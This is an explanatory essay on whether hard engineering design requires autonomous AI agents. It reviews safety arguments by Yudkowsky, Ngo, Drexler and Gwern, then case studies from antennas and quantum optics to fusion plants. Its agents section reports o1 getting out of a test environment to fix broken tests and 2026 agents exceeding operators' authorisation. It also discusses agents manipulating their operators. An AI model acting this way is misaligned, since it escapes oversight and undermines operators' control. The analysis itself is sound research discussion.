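In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" without agency. It would explain observations but not act to achieve goals in the world. One part would generate theories, another would use them to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. This goes further than Karnofsky's tool because it includes the search for new explanations, which is where conceptual inventions often start.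 But it is a research proposal, so it is not yet evidence that a system built this way would match an agent on a hard project.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a political case for a similar boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that governments should prevent that combination while companies keep building powerful tools. He expects such tools to bring most of what people want from AI. If hard engineering needs all three properties together, his policy would also mean giving up some of the technologies people hope to get from AI.

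### Why hard problems might produce agents

Yudkowsky had already argued that even an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, must have goals of a kind because it has to decide how to think. It has to plan what to find out and pick an answer from an enormous number of possible ones. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he renamed Karnofsky's tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which emphasizes the planning that Karnofsky's tool and agent have in common.

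Yudkowsky developed the point in September 2021, in long online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the two later published. They were discussing what a first, very capable AI system could do to stop anyone else from building one that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky used self-replicating nanosystems that melt computer chips as an example of the power he thought was needed, though he said this wasn't his actual plan. Even if such machines are physically possible, designing them is a problem well beyond any that human engineers have solved.

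His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A very hard design problem contains many different sub-problems.
2. The easiest way for training to produce a system that solves them all is for the system to acquire general methods that work on all of them, such as forming hypotheses, planning experiments and searching for actions that lead to a given result.
3. Those methods also work on other targets, including the people who run the system.
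4. Therefore a system trained to do very hard design will, by default, be able to pursue open-ended aims as well.

Yudkowsky compared this with training a program to drive red cars. The program could also drive blue cars without being taught to, because both take the same skills. Someone could perhaps build a program that drives only red cars, but that would take extra effort, and ordinary training wouldn't produce one first.

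Yudkowsky considered whether an AI system could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He also told Ngo that "very very little is universally necessary" across the range of possible designs. His claim was about what developers are likely to get first from methods like today's. Citing him as showing that hard design is impossible without an open-ended agent overstates his conclusion.

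He also treated some kinds of intellectual work as safer than others. He thought a superhuman theorem prover might plausibly work without being an agent, and a proof checker can score its output. He considered it more dangerous for a system to interpret results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran, because it would have to form hypotheses about the real world. Active science would be more dangerous still, because the system would also have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences.

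Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting the folded shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently done very well. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference might be decisive. If the two posed the same kind of challenge, he said, a successor to AlphaFold could perhaps design nanotechnology as safely as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes. He didn't think the challenges were the same, but conceded that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2 would be possible with so little general intelligence.

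Ngo doubted that the ability to do science and the drive to pursue goals would develop together so readily in machines. Humans evolved in harsh surroundings where gaining power helped them survive, but a network trained on scientific problems has faced no such pressure. He imagined a system that understands experiments very well over a few days but stops working coherently if it runs for a month, because nobody trained it for longer work. He also suggested that people could do the parts of the work that less general systems can't. Ngo later began a written statement of his case by observing that AI systems far from general had already met several of the field's "grand challenges".

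Yudkowsky replied that humans did not evolve to build nuclear power stations either. Evolution selected for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities also worked for building reactors. This is good evidence that general abilities can apply to tasks very different from the ones that produced them. It is weaker evidence that such abilities must come with the pursuit of power, because humans are only one species, and their evolution rewarded both. Yudkowsky said he found the deeper reasons very hard to convey, so a reader can't check every step of his argument.

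Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that today's language models owe much of their skill to what people have already written. He expects that a more powerful kind of AI would build up new understanding for itself, as people did when they developed languages, mathematics and industry over thousands of years without an outside teacher. On this view, dividing a project into tasks works well only when the concepts it needs already exist, because creating new ones takes long exploration, in which the explorer keeps deciding which ideas to pursue and which to drop.

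This alone doesn't show that a person can't make those decisions. The disagreement is largely about whether hard projects keep producing sub-problems that need new concepts, and whether people can then set up the right tasks fast enough.

### A joint that seizes

Suppose a team is developing a rotating joint made from a few thousand atoms. The simulator models the atoms for a millionth of a second at a time and shows the joint turning freely. In the laboratory, the joint turns for an hour and then stops.

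Nobody planned for this sub-problem, and more searching won't solve it. The simulator can't simulate anything close to an hour, and it assumes that the chemical bonds between atoms never change. If the joint seizes because its surface occasionally forms a new bond with a molecule in the surrounding liquid, neither the design space nor the evaluator contains the cause. Someone has to think of that cause, find a way to test it, and change how the team describes the joint.

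In Drexler's approach, the team leader asks one service to list explanations that fit the records, and it suggests dirt in the liquid, slow bending and a stray bond. Another service designs an experiment to distinguish between them, and the team approves it. The results point to the stray bond. The leader then has the simulator extended to cover that reaction, adds a requirement that the surface must not react with the liquid, and runs the original search again. A service may have come up with the new concept, but none of the services ever had an aim beyond its current task. People decided the failure was worth investigating and accepted the answer.

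Yudkowsky could accept every step of this account and still be worried. To explain the failure, the system had to form hypotheses about the real world and search for an informative experiment. Those are the general methods in his argument, and splitting them between services may change little if the same general model performs them all. He told Ngo that the danger lies in the work people are trying to do, however they do it. He also said that a very capable planner that only describes its plans is one line of code away from a system that carries them out.

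Byrnes's argument suggests a different difficulty, which is that people may not know what to ask. The team leader knew because the joint had visibly stopped. In a less familiar field, the useful step might be to notice that two seemingly unrelated oddities have the same cause, and nobody can request that analysis until they suspect a connection. A service could search all the team's records for unexplained patterns, but someone would have to give it very wide scope, and it would then choose some of its own problems. People could still decide which of its findings to pursue.

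How much human decisions slow the project depends on what else has to happen. Suppose the joint is one of 500 such sub-problems, and each appears only after the team has solved the one before. An unaided team needs 60 days of thought for each. AI needs one day, and people who stay involved need three more to understand and approve its answer. The table gives the total time with and without a ten-day laboratory test for each sub-problem.

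| Who does the thinking | Without laboratory tests | With a ten-day test each time |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82 years | 96 years |
| AI, with people approving each answer | 5.5 years | 19 years |
| AI alone | 1.4 years | 15 years |

Removing people from the process makes it four times faster in the column without tests, but saves only about a fifth of the time in the column with tests, where laboratory work takes up most of the time. In both columns, AI with human approval is much faster than people alone. The figures are invented, but they show that agents can have a large advantage in software or mathematics and a much smaller one in projects that wait on physical tests.

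The three days allowed for review are the assumption most open to challenge. If an explanation relies on ideas that no reviewer knows, review could take three months, or the reviewers could give up and approve whatever they receive. Drexler expects other AI systems to help by criticising proposals and explaining their consequences. The team can also run the improved joint for a year without understanding why it works. That would show that the joint turns, but it wouldn't reveal other properties that nobody had thought to test.

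### Necessary, more efficient, or favoured by competition

People often merge three claims about agents, though the evidence for each is different. The claims are that hard design is impossible without agents, that agents do it faster or better, and that competition will lead people to use them whatever the risks.

The efficiency argument for autonomous agents is strong, and its fullest version is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The essay starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the gain from removing that person grows.

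Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which of 1,024 motor speeds a pump begins to cavitate. Testing speeds at random may take hundreds of trials. A program that picks each speed can start in the middle, discard half the range after each result, and find the answer in ten trials. In the simple cases Gwern cites, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Similarly, AlphaGo reached superhuman strength only after it moved from predicting human moves to playing against itself.

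These are good reasons to let a program choose its own steps within a task. They give much less support to open-ended agents, because a program that halves a range of motor speeds has no goal beyond finding the threshold. Drexler would call it a service. Many of Gwern's other examples are similar, such as networks that decide which part of an image to examine more closely.

Gwern also gives a short proof that, with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool. The proof is correct about performance on the task, but it leaves out the work of supervising the agent and any damage the agent does. It also allows for the agent and the tool to perform equally well on a particular job.

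*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool would recommend. If people ask a tool for the best plan, and the tool is the most capable resource they have, the best plan may be to let it act. This is also an argument about efficiency. People can reject such a plan, or exclude it in advance, and accept a slower one.

Competition may lead people to adopt autonomous agents even if they don't need them. Gwern thinks law and fear of disasters may delay this, but that the pressure will always exist. People who supervise capable machines also lose their skills and begin to introduce more errors than they fix. In chess matches that allowed players to use computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided who lost, and people now help mostly by preparing openings. However, chess has fixed rules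 and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about projects in which people are still discovering what they want.

Drexler expects competition to push people to hand fast decisions to AI much more than slow ones. A missile defence system may have to respond before anyone can think, but a government choosing a long-term strategy has time to compare options, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In engineering, machines would take over the choice of the next simulation long before the choice of what to build. The argument is plausible for the largest decisions but less reassuring about the thousands of smaller ones in between, where a firm that skips a three-day review will finish ahead of one that doesn't.

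By 2026, companies were using agents widely, which bears most directly on the argument about competition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, says that companies try to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. That has largely proved right. However, most of these agents still work towards goals that people set, so their popularity is weak evidence of demand for machines that choose their own aims.

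The same page claims that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as they become more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Such initiative fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than Ngo's. But companies were also training their models to act as agents, so the spread of agents doesn't show how much agency would have appeared without that training. In 2026, agents at more than one company went beyond what their operators had authorised, which is one reason some people prefer the bounded route even where it is slower.

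The wide use of agents is also some evidence that they are more efficient, at least where actions are cheap and software can check the results quickly. It is weaker evidence for projects that need expensive physical tests. In the Boston laboratory, GPT-5 still relied on people for part of the work, which is close to Ngo's picture of people filling in the gaps.

The popularity of agents is almost no evidence that they are necessary, because people regularly use a faster method when a slower one would also work. A direct test would give two teams the same hard project and the same AI models, but let only one team run the models as agents. If the team without agents finished the project, but later than the other team, that would be evidence against the need for agents. If it got stuck on a sub-problem that the agents solved, and more time and human attention didn't help, that would be evidence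 that agents are necessary.

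## What machines have designed from human requirements

Engineers have given machines bounded design tasks since at least the early 1980s, and have built and tested some of the resulting designs. These cases are the most direct evidence of what machines can design when people set the requirements. They also help separate the machines' contributions from the people's, because the people involved usually describe what they fixed before the search began.

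### A war fleet and an antenna

EURISKO, the program that encouraged Drexler, became known for designing fleets for a game. In July 1981, players of the science-fiction war game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to choose a national champion. Each player brought a fleet that obeyed hundreds of pages of rules and cost no more than a trillion imaginary credits, as Johnson (1984) describes in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Johnson counted about fifty factors in a single ship, such as its armour thickness and fuel load.

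Lenat's program simulated battles between candidate fleets and used the results to improve them. It could also revise its own rules of thumb about what to try next. It arrived at a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, which looked odd to experienced players but won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a different fleet.

The game's publishers had set the rules, the budget and what counted as winning. Lenat supplied the program's starting knowledge and discarded its unpromising results. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%. Nobody can check that division, but Lenat had an interest in making his program look good, so he probably didn't underrate its share by much. The game also gave EURISKO an unusually good evaluator. A game's rules determine everything that can happen in it, so a program that applies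 them correctly can't miss an effect the way a program designing a pump might miss cavitation.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. The mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings.

The antenna had to meet numerical requirements. In every compass direction, at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At the transmitting frequency, it had to reflect less than about 1% of the power back towards the transmitter. It had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

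The engineers decided that the antenna would have four identical arms of bent wire. They described an arm as a short program, with instructions such as "add this length of wire" and "turn by this angle", and the algorithm varied those instructions. A simulator then calculated how each antenna would radiate. The engineers combined the simulator's results into one score by multiplying a penalty for reflected power by two penalties for weak signals.

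While the first evolved antenna was going through flight tests, NASA changed the satellites' orbit. The antenna now also had to send some signal straight along its axis. A symmetrical four-armed antenna sends none in that direction, so searching through more four-armed designs could not have met the new requirement. The engineers saw this, switched to a single arm and rewrote how the algorithm scored designs. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make accurately. The algorithm then produced a new design, and the revision took less than a month.

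Engineers confirmed in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that the new antenna met the requirements, and it launched on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor designed by conventional methods. The evolved design took about three person-months and the conventional one about five.

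The saving in labour is modest, and the gain in efficiency is harder to credit to the algorithm alone. The contractor's antenna was a different type, four wires wound in a helix, so some of the improvement may have come from the engineers' decision to use a bent wire. The algorithm contributed the wire's crooked shape, which hardly anyone would have drawn by hand.

### Experiments that physicists had to decipher

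Physicists have gone further than the antenna engineers in trying to learn from machine designs. Much of this work began with Mario Krenn, a quantum physicist then at the University of Vienna. In 2013 and 2014, he and his colleagues wanted to produce three photons, or particles of light, in a particular entangled state. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measuring one affects what can be predicted about the others. Each photon could be in state 0, 1 or 2, and the team wanted a combination of 000, 111 and 222, so that anyone who found one photon in state 1 would know that the others were too.

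The physicists worked at a blackboard for months without finding an arrangement of equipment that would do this. Krenn then wrote MELVIN, a program that randomly combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts and calculated what each arrangement would produce. MELVIN found a solution within hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. Krenn later had the program add useful arrangements to its stock of parts so it could build larger designs from them.

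The experiment worked after four more years in the laboratory. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Krenn recalls how his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, explained the team's failure to find the arrangement themselves. The state they wanted was symmetrical but MELVIN's arrangement was not, so they had probably been looking for the wrong kind of arrangement. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told the magazine he felt the team could have come up with it too, though they hadn't, and he thought MELVIN had mainly saved time.

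A later result is a better candidate for a new idea. Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and expected at most nine dimensions from combining them. MELVIN found one rare arrangement that produced far more. Krenn first suspected a bug, but eventually worked out that the arrangement behaved as if it had more than two crystals, with the photons' paths laid exactly on top of each other.

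When paths overlap in this way, the detectors can't show which crystal a pair came from. In quantum theory, physicists then add the waves for the two possibilities before calculating the rate. Suppose each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs a second. If the two waves are in step, the combined wave is twice as high, and because the rate is proportional to the square of the height, the detectors register 4,000 pairs a second rather than 2,000. If the waves are exactly out of step, the detectors register none.

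Physicists had already demonstrated this effect with two crystals in the early 1990s, and Zeilinger had led one of the teams. MELVIN used it in a more complicated setting that nobody had tried. Krenn's group recognised the effect in MELVIN's arrangement and generalised it to any number of crystals. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum physicist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of this generalisation in the decades since the first experiments. A Chinese team working with Krenn later built a four-crystal version on a single chip.

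Krenn's group later wrote programs whose results were easier to read. One of them, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a network of points and lines. It starts from a very general network and adjusts it until the calculated output matches the quantum state the researchers asked for. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Krenn's student Soren Arlt used this approach to look for the best way to entangle two photons that have never met. Zeilinger had shown how to do this in 1993. The program's arrangement looked nothing like his, and when Arlt showed it to Krenn, Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong".

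The design was simpler than Zeilinger's, and it used ideas from multiphoton interference, which physicists had treated as a separate subject. Krenn's group checked it with an independent mathematical analysis. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked. This is about as clear as such evidence gets, because the requirement came first, the design surprised the experts who had asked for it, and a different group tested it.

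In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and Champion argue that whenever a machine answers a question that people could not, its solution must contain new ideas they can learn from. This is too strong, because a long search can also succeed by finding a lucky combination of familiar parts, which is roughly how Fickler sees the first MELVIN result. A result from another program, Theseus, supports the weaker claim that such solutions can teach people something new. Theseus solved a problem about entangling particles with two possible states each, and its solution was simple enough for the researchers to see at once why it worked and extend it to particles with more states.

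### A gravitational-wave detector, step by step

The most ambitious designs from this line of work are for detectors of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from violent events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the two halves along four-kilometre arms at right angles, and recombines them. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the recombined light.

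In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better detector layouts. A program can't easily search through layouts one at a time, because even ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. The physicists therefore built a universal template, a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, and let an optimiser adjust every part. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the optimiser can follow the slope of the score from one layout to another by changing a few hundred numbers.

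People fixed the template, the frequencies of interest and the practical limits, such as a maximum arm length of four kilometres and a maximum mirror mass of 200 kilograms. A simulator then calculated the sensitivity of each design. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor, and produced more than 50 layouts that beat the team's baseline. This demanding baseline was LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people, with its settings optimised separately for each target.

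| What the detector should observe | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of sources | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These are the best values in each range, and averages can be much lower. For supernovae, Krenn and colleagues give an average gain of 1.6. Even that would be useful, because a detector that reaches 1.6 times as far covers about four times the volume of space.

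The broadband design shows how the parts work together. After the physicists had simplified it, it worked like this:

1. Two 36-watt lasers feed the two arms separately. Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser and splits its beam.
2. The light from the arms meets at a beam splitter in the corner, which has two exits. The lasers run exactly out of step, so their light leaves the two exits with opposite signs. The signal from a gravitational wave leaves both exits with the same sign.
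3. A mirror closes one exit and sends its light back. At the remaining exit, the laser light now largely cancels, while the signals reinforce each other.
4. The light then enters a three-kilometre chamber between two mirrors, which acts as a filter. Random changes in the light's brightness have pushed on the mirrors in the arms and disturbed its timing, so the two kinds of noise are linked. The filter adjusts each frequency so that the detector can read the light in a way that makes much of this linked noise cancel out.
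5. A one-way optical device returns a little of the filtered light to the arms. This sets up a weak resonance that improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4.

The idea behind the fourth step was already in the literature. Rana Adhikari of Caltech told Quanta Magazine that the team took months to understand what the program had done. They then realised that it probably relied on principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. The program's design differs from the older scheme by returning some light to the arms, which nobody on the team had asked for.

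The machine therefore produced the layout, while the concept, meaning an idea that someone could explain and use elsewhere, came partly from earlier theorists and partly from the people who read the design. Under a strict test, the machine made no conceptual invention, because the template could already express this layout before the search began. The template was the new way of describing the problem, and people invented it. But the physicists who drew up the template did not know it included this layout, and Adhikari said he would have called the layout ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

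Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the simulations needed close supervision. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the optimiser found useless ones that were sensitive only at those frequencies. After simplifying the best designs, the team calculated that random motion in the mirrors' coatings would cause unacceptable noise that the score had left out, then reran the optimisation with longer minimum distances between mirrors. To get a simpler version of the neutron-star design, they gave up half its sensitivity, which would cut expected detections by a factor of about eight.

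*Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity page by Adhikari's group, adds that some beam splitters would have to match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%. Adhikari estimates that the ideas would have improved LIGO by 10 to 15% had they been available when it was built. That is valuable in a machine that thousands of people have spent decades refining, but it is far below the figures in the table.

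Krenn and colleagues list three conditions for using this approach elsewhere: a huge space to search, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Simulator speed is already a problem in their own field. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) write that the computation conventional simulators require is a major limitation as designs become more complex, and propose neural networks that imitate the simulator with much less computation. The networks add their own errors to the simulator's, so engineers who search with them still need to check the best designs with the full simulator.

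### Rocket engines, chips and algorithms

Companies have applied machine design to products, though they are often the only source for their own results. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a system called Noyron. Users enter requirements such as the thrust and the propellants, and Noyron generates the shape of the whole engine, including the cooling channels inside its walls, ready for a 3D printer. The company says one engine went from final specification to manufacture in less than two weeks. In June 2024, the company fired that engine at a British test site. The engine worked on the first attempt and produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift roughly half a tonne.

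Designing a working rocket engine is a severe test, since a badly cooled engine can melt within seconds. But Noyron is mostly rules and physical formulas that engineers wrote as software. It did not learn them from data, and some people would not call it AI. The working principle of a liquid-fuelled engine is also about a century old. Noyron is good evidence that a machine can do detailed design quickly once people have written down how an expert does it, but it provides very little evidence about where new principles come from.

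Google's work on chip layout shows how hard it can be to tell whether a machine has done better than the alternatives. A chip contains large blocks, such as areas of memory, and engineers have to place them so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could do this in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as those of human experts. People supplied the list of blocks and connections, the area of the chip and the formula for scoring layouts. Google used the method to design its own AI chips, which it then manufactured.

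Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and commercial software often did at least as well. One of those techniques was simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because Kahng's team had not first trained the system on other chips and had used much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and did not retract it, but added an addendum.

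The manufactured chips show that the system's layouts are good enough to use. Another method might have produced equally good layouts, but nobody makes the same commercial chip twice to find out. Which search method is best matters little for a forecast about narrow engineering AI, since they all work to human requirements. The dispute matters more as a warning that "better than experts" depends heavily on which experts were compared, what software they used and how much time they had.

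AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general language models within a traditional search. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator to score the results. Versions of Gemini, Google's general model, propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs each new program, and the system keeps the best ones as examples for later prompts. The models may have broad knowledge of other subjects, but here they only suggest edits, and the system judges those edits only by their scores.

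Google's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. Google also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of the company's data centres, but outsiders can't check this as easily.

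Program code is a much wider design space than Krenn's template, so AlphaEvolve relies on language models to propose edits that are likely to make sense. It still needs an evaluator that a computer can run many times, which is much easier to provide for algorithms than for jet engines.

### Language models on whole design jobs

In all of these cases, people set the requirements and set up the search. Engineers at Duke University tested whether language models could set up the search instead. The task was to design *metamaterials*, which get their electromagnetic properties from tiny repeated structures, to produce a given response. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *“Virtual Scientists” Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025) describes how one model organised the data, another wrote a neural network to predict how a structure would behave, another checked the work, and another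 used the network to search backwards from the desired response to a structure. A coordinating model decided whether they needed more data or more attempts.

The researchers gave the system problems that their laboratory had already solved. Over thousands of trials, it did worse on average than the laboratory's earlier PhD students, but its best designs were comparable to theirs. The school points out that the goal in this field is one great design. That is a fair point where a simulator can pick out the best of thousands of designs with little effort.

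The people at Duke had still chosen the problem and developed the search method the models followed. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues take the same view of agents across the field in their 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*. They write that agents can run long sequences of simulations and design steps, but that their effectiveness depends on objectives, physical models and validation procedures that come from people.

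The most ambitious commercial plan to automate far more of this work comes from Prometheus, a company led by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and former Google executive Vik Bajaj, which says it wants to build an "artificial general engineer". Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reported in June 2026 that the company had about 150 employees and had raised another $12 billion. Bezos said that if a customer wanted an existing jet engine with 10% more thrust, it could take ten years. He hopes to make the cycle from idea to manufactured product at least ten times faster.

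Despite the name, this is a plan for narrow engineering AI. The customer supplies the need and the requirement, and GeekWire (2026) reported that Bezos had earlier compared the product to "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design. The jet engine is also a harder case than anything Duke tried, because part of those ten years goes on building engines, running them and satisfying regulators. If that part takes five years and Prometheus can't shorten it, even instantaneous design would only halve the total.

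The founders offered no finished design or test result to support the claim. They would not say how they are training the system or when they will release a first product, and they acknowledged that there is no internet-sized collection of manufacturing data to train it on. The $12 billion shows that investors think the goal is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence of what AI can design than NASA's bent-wire antenna.

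### Counting the attempts

The Nanjing experiment refutes the claim that a machine working to a human requirement can only return variations on what experts would have drawn. But we can't estimate from this one success how often to expect similar results, because we have no count of the failed attempts.

Some of those failures happen within a project. Linden and colleagues ran their algorithm many times and picked the best antenna for testing. Suppose a program produces a good design in only 1% of its runs. It has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one in 500 runs, and a paper about that design would read much like a paper about a program that succeeds in 90% of its runs. This difference in success rate is unimportant when a run takes a few minutes of computing, but it determines whether the project is affordable if every run ends in a prototype.

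Whole projects also go unreported. An engineer who spends a year on an evolved gearbox and ends up with something worse than the standard one has little reason to write it up, and a company has good reason not to publish it. If twenty teams try and three succeed, a reader may hear only about the three. Google DeepMind's figures for AlphaEvolve are more useful because they include the cases in which the system found nothing new. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. The company chose the problems, so this is still not a random sample.

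Even an accurate success rate would apply mainly to problems like the ones in the sample. People tried machine design on game fleets, antennas, optics and algorithms partly because a computer could score the candidates quickly and fairly accurately. Designers of proteins and fusion plants evaluate candidates differently, so a success rate from optics would be a poor guide to either field. None of the designs described here is close to transformative in its effects, so the record contains no example of the outcome being forecast.

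Medical researchers register trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results never appear. Engineers could register design projects the same way, recording the requirements, the design space and the budget in advance and reporting every outcome. This would also settle many arguments about which ideas came from the engineers and which from the machine, because the design space would be on record before the machine produced anything.

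## A fusion power plant as a test case

Engineers can write down most of the requirements for a fusion power plant, but they can check only some of them by calculation. Fusion is therefore a harder test of narrow engineering AI than antennas or optics, where a simulator could score designs on most of the requirements that mattered.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Deuterium and tritium nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles, and a magnetic field can hold it away from the reactor walls.

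Most magnetic designs hold the plasma in a ring. A *tokamak* makes part of its field with an electric current through the plasma, while a *stellarator* uses only external coils, as NS Energy's *QI Stellarators Move Into the Spotlight for Fusion Commercialisation* explains. A stellarator doesn't depend on a plasma current that can fail suddenly, but its designers have to find a complicated three-dimensional field that works and coils that can produce it.

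### What the plant has to do

The plasma must be dense enough, hot enough and well enough insulated for fusion to keep it hot. Physicists combine these conditions in the *triple product*, which is density × temperature × confinement time. The confinement time measures how slowly heat leaks out. A plasma that heats itself entirely needs a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹, in units of particles per cubic metre, kiloelectronvolts and seconds. It would reach this with a density of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre (about 250,000 times thinner than air), a temperature of 15 kiloelectronvolts (about 170 million degrees) and a confinement time of two seconds.

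A plant can also run with some outside heating. Q is the ratio of fusion power to heating power. The Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, reached a Q of about 0.67 in 1997. A power plant needs a Q far above 1, because it loses energy each time it converts heat to electricity or electricity to heat.

Suppose a plant produces 1,000 megawatts (MW) of fusion power. The neutrons carry 800 MW into the *blanket*, a thick layer around the plasma, where nuclear reactions raise their contribution by 10%. A turbine turns 40% of all the heat into electricity. The heating system delivers half of the electricity it draws, and the pumps, refrigerators and other equipment need 50 MW. If H is the heating power that reaches the plasma, the net output in megawatts is

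0.4 × (200 + 880 + H) − 2H − 50.

| Q | Heating power in the plasma | Gross electricity | Electricity for heating | Net electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 MW | 512 MW | 400 MW | 62 MW |
| 10 | 100 MW | 472 MW | 200 MW | 222 MW |
| 20 | 50 MW | 452 MW | 100 MW | 302 MW |
| 40 | 25 MW | 442 MW | 50 MW | 342 MW |

This plant breaks even on electricity at a Q of about 4.2. Raising Q from 5 to 10 adds 160 MW of net output, but raising it from 20 to 40 adds only 40 MW. Once Q reaches 20, raising it further matters less than keeping the plant running. At that Q, the plant would sell about 2.1 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 80% of the time and 1.3 if it ran half the time.

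The plant also has to make its own tritium, which is very scarce in nature and decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A thousand megawatts of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation, and the civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Engineers put lithium in the blanket because a neutron that strikes a lithium nucleus can produce a tritium nucleus. The *tritium breeding ratio* is the number of tritium nuclei made for each one burned. At a ratio of 1.05 the plant gains 2.8 kilograms a year before losses, and at 0.95 it falls short by the same amount. Some neutrons hit steel or escape through openings, so most designs include beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck.

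Heat is another constraint. In the plant with a Q of 20, the helium and the heating system put 250 MW into the plasma, all of which must come out. If half of it leaves as light spread over the walls, the other 125 MW flows in a thin layer to the *divertor*, the part that takes the exhaust. If that layer lands on an area of two square metres, each receives about 62 MW, roughly what a square metre of the Sun's surface gives off. Solid, water-cooled surfaces can withstand about 10 MW per square metre continuously, so designers have to spread the exhaust over a larger area or cool it before it reaches the divertor.

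Finally, the parts have to last. If 800 MW of neutrons pass through a wall of 400 square metres, they knock each atom in the steel out of place about 20 times a year on average. They also create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle.

### What engineers can calculate

| Requirement | What calculation already gives | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Triple product | The balance of forces in the plasma, the coil currents, and an estimate of heat leakage | How a magnetically confined plasma behaves when its own helium supplies most of the heat |
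| Net electricity | Almost everything, once Q and the efficiencies are known | The share of the year a plant can run |
| Tritium breeding | The paths and reactions of neutrons in a given blanket | Breeding and recovery of tritium in a complete, working blanket |
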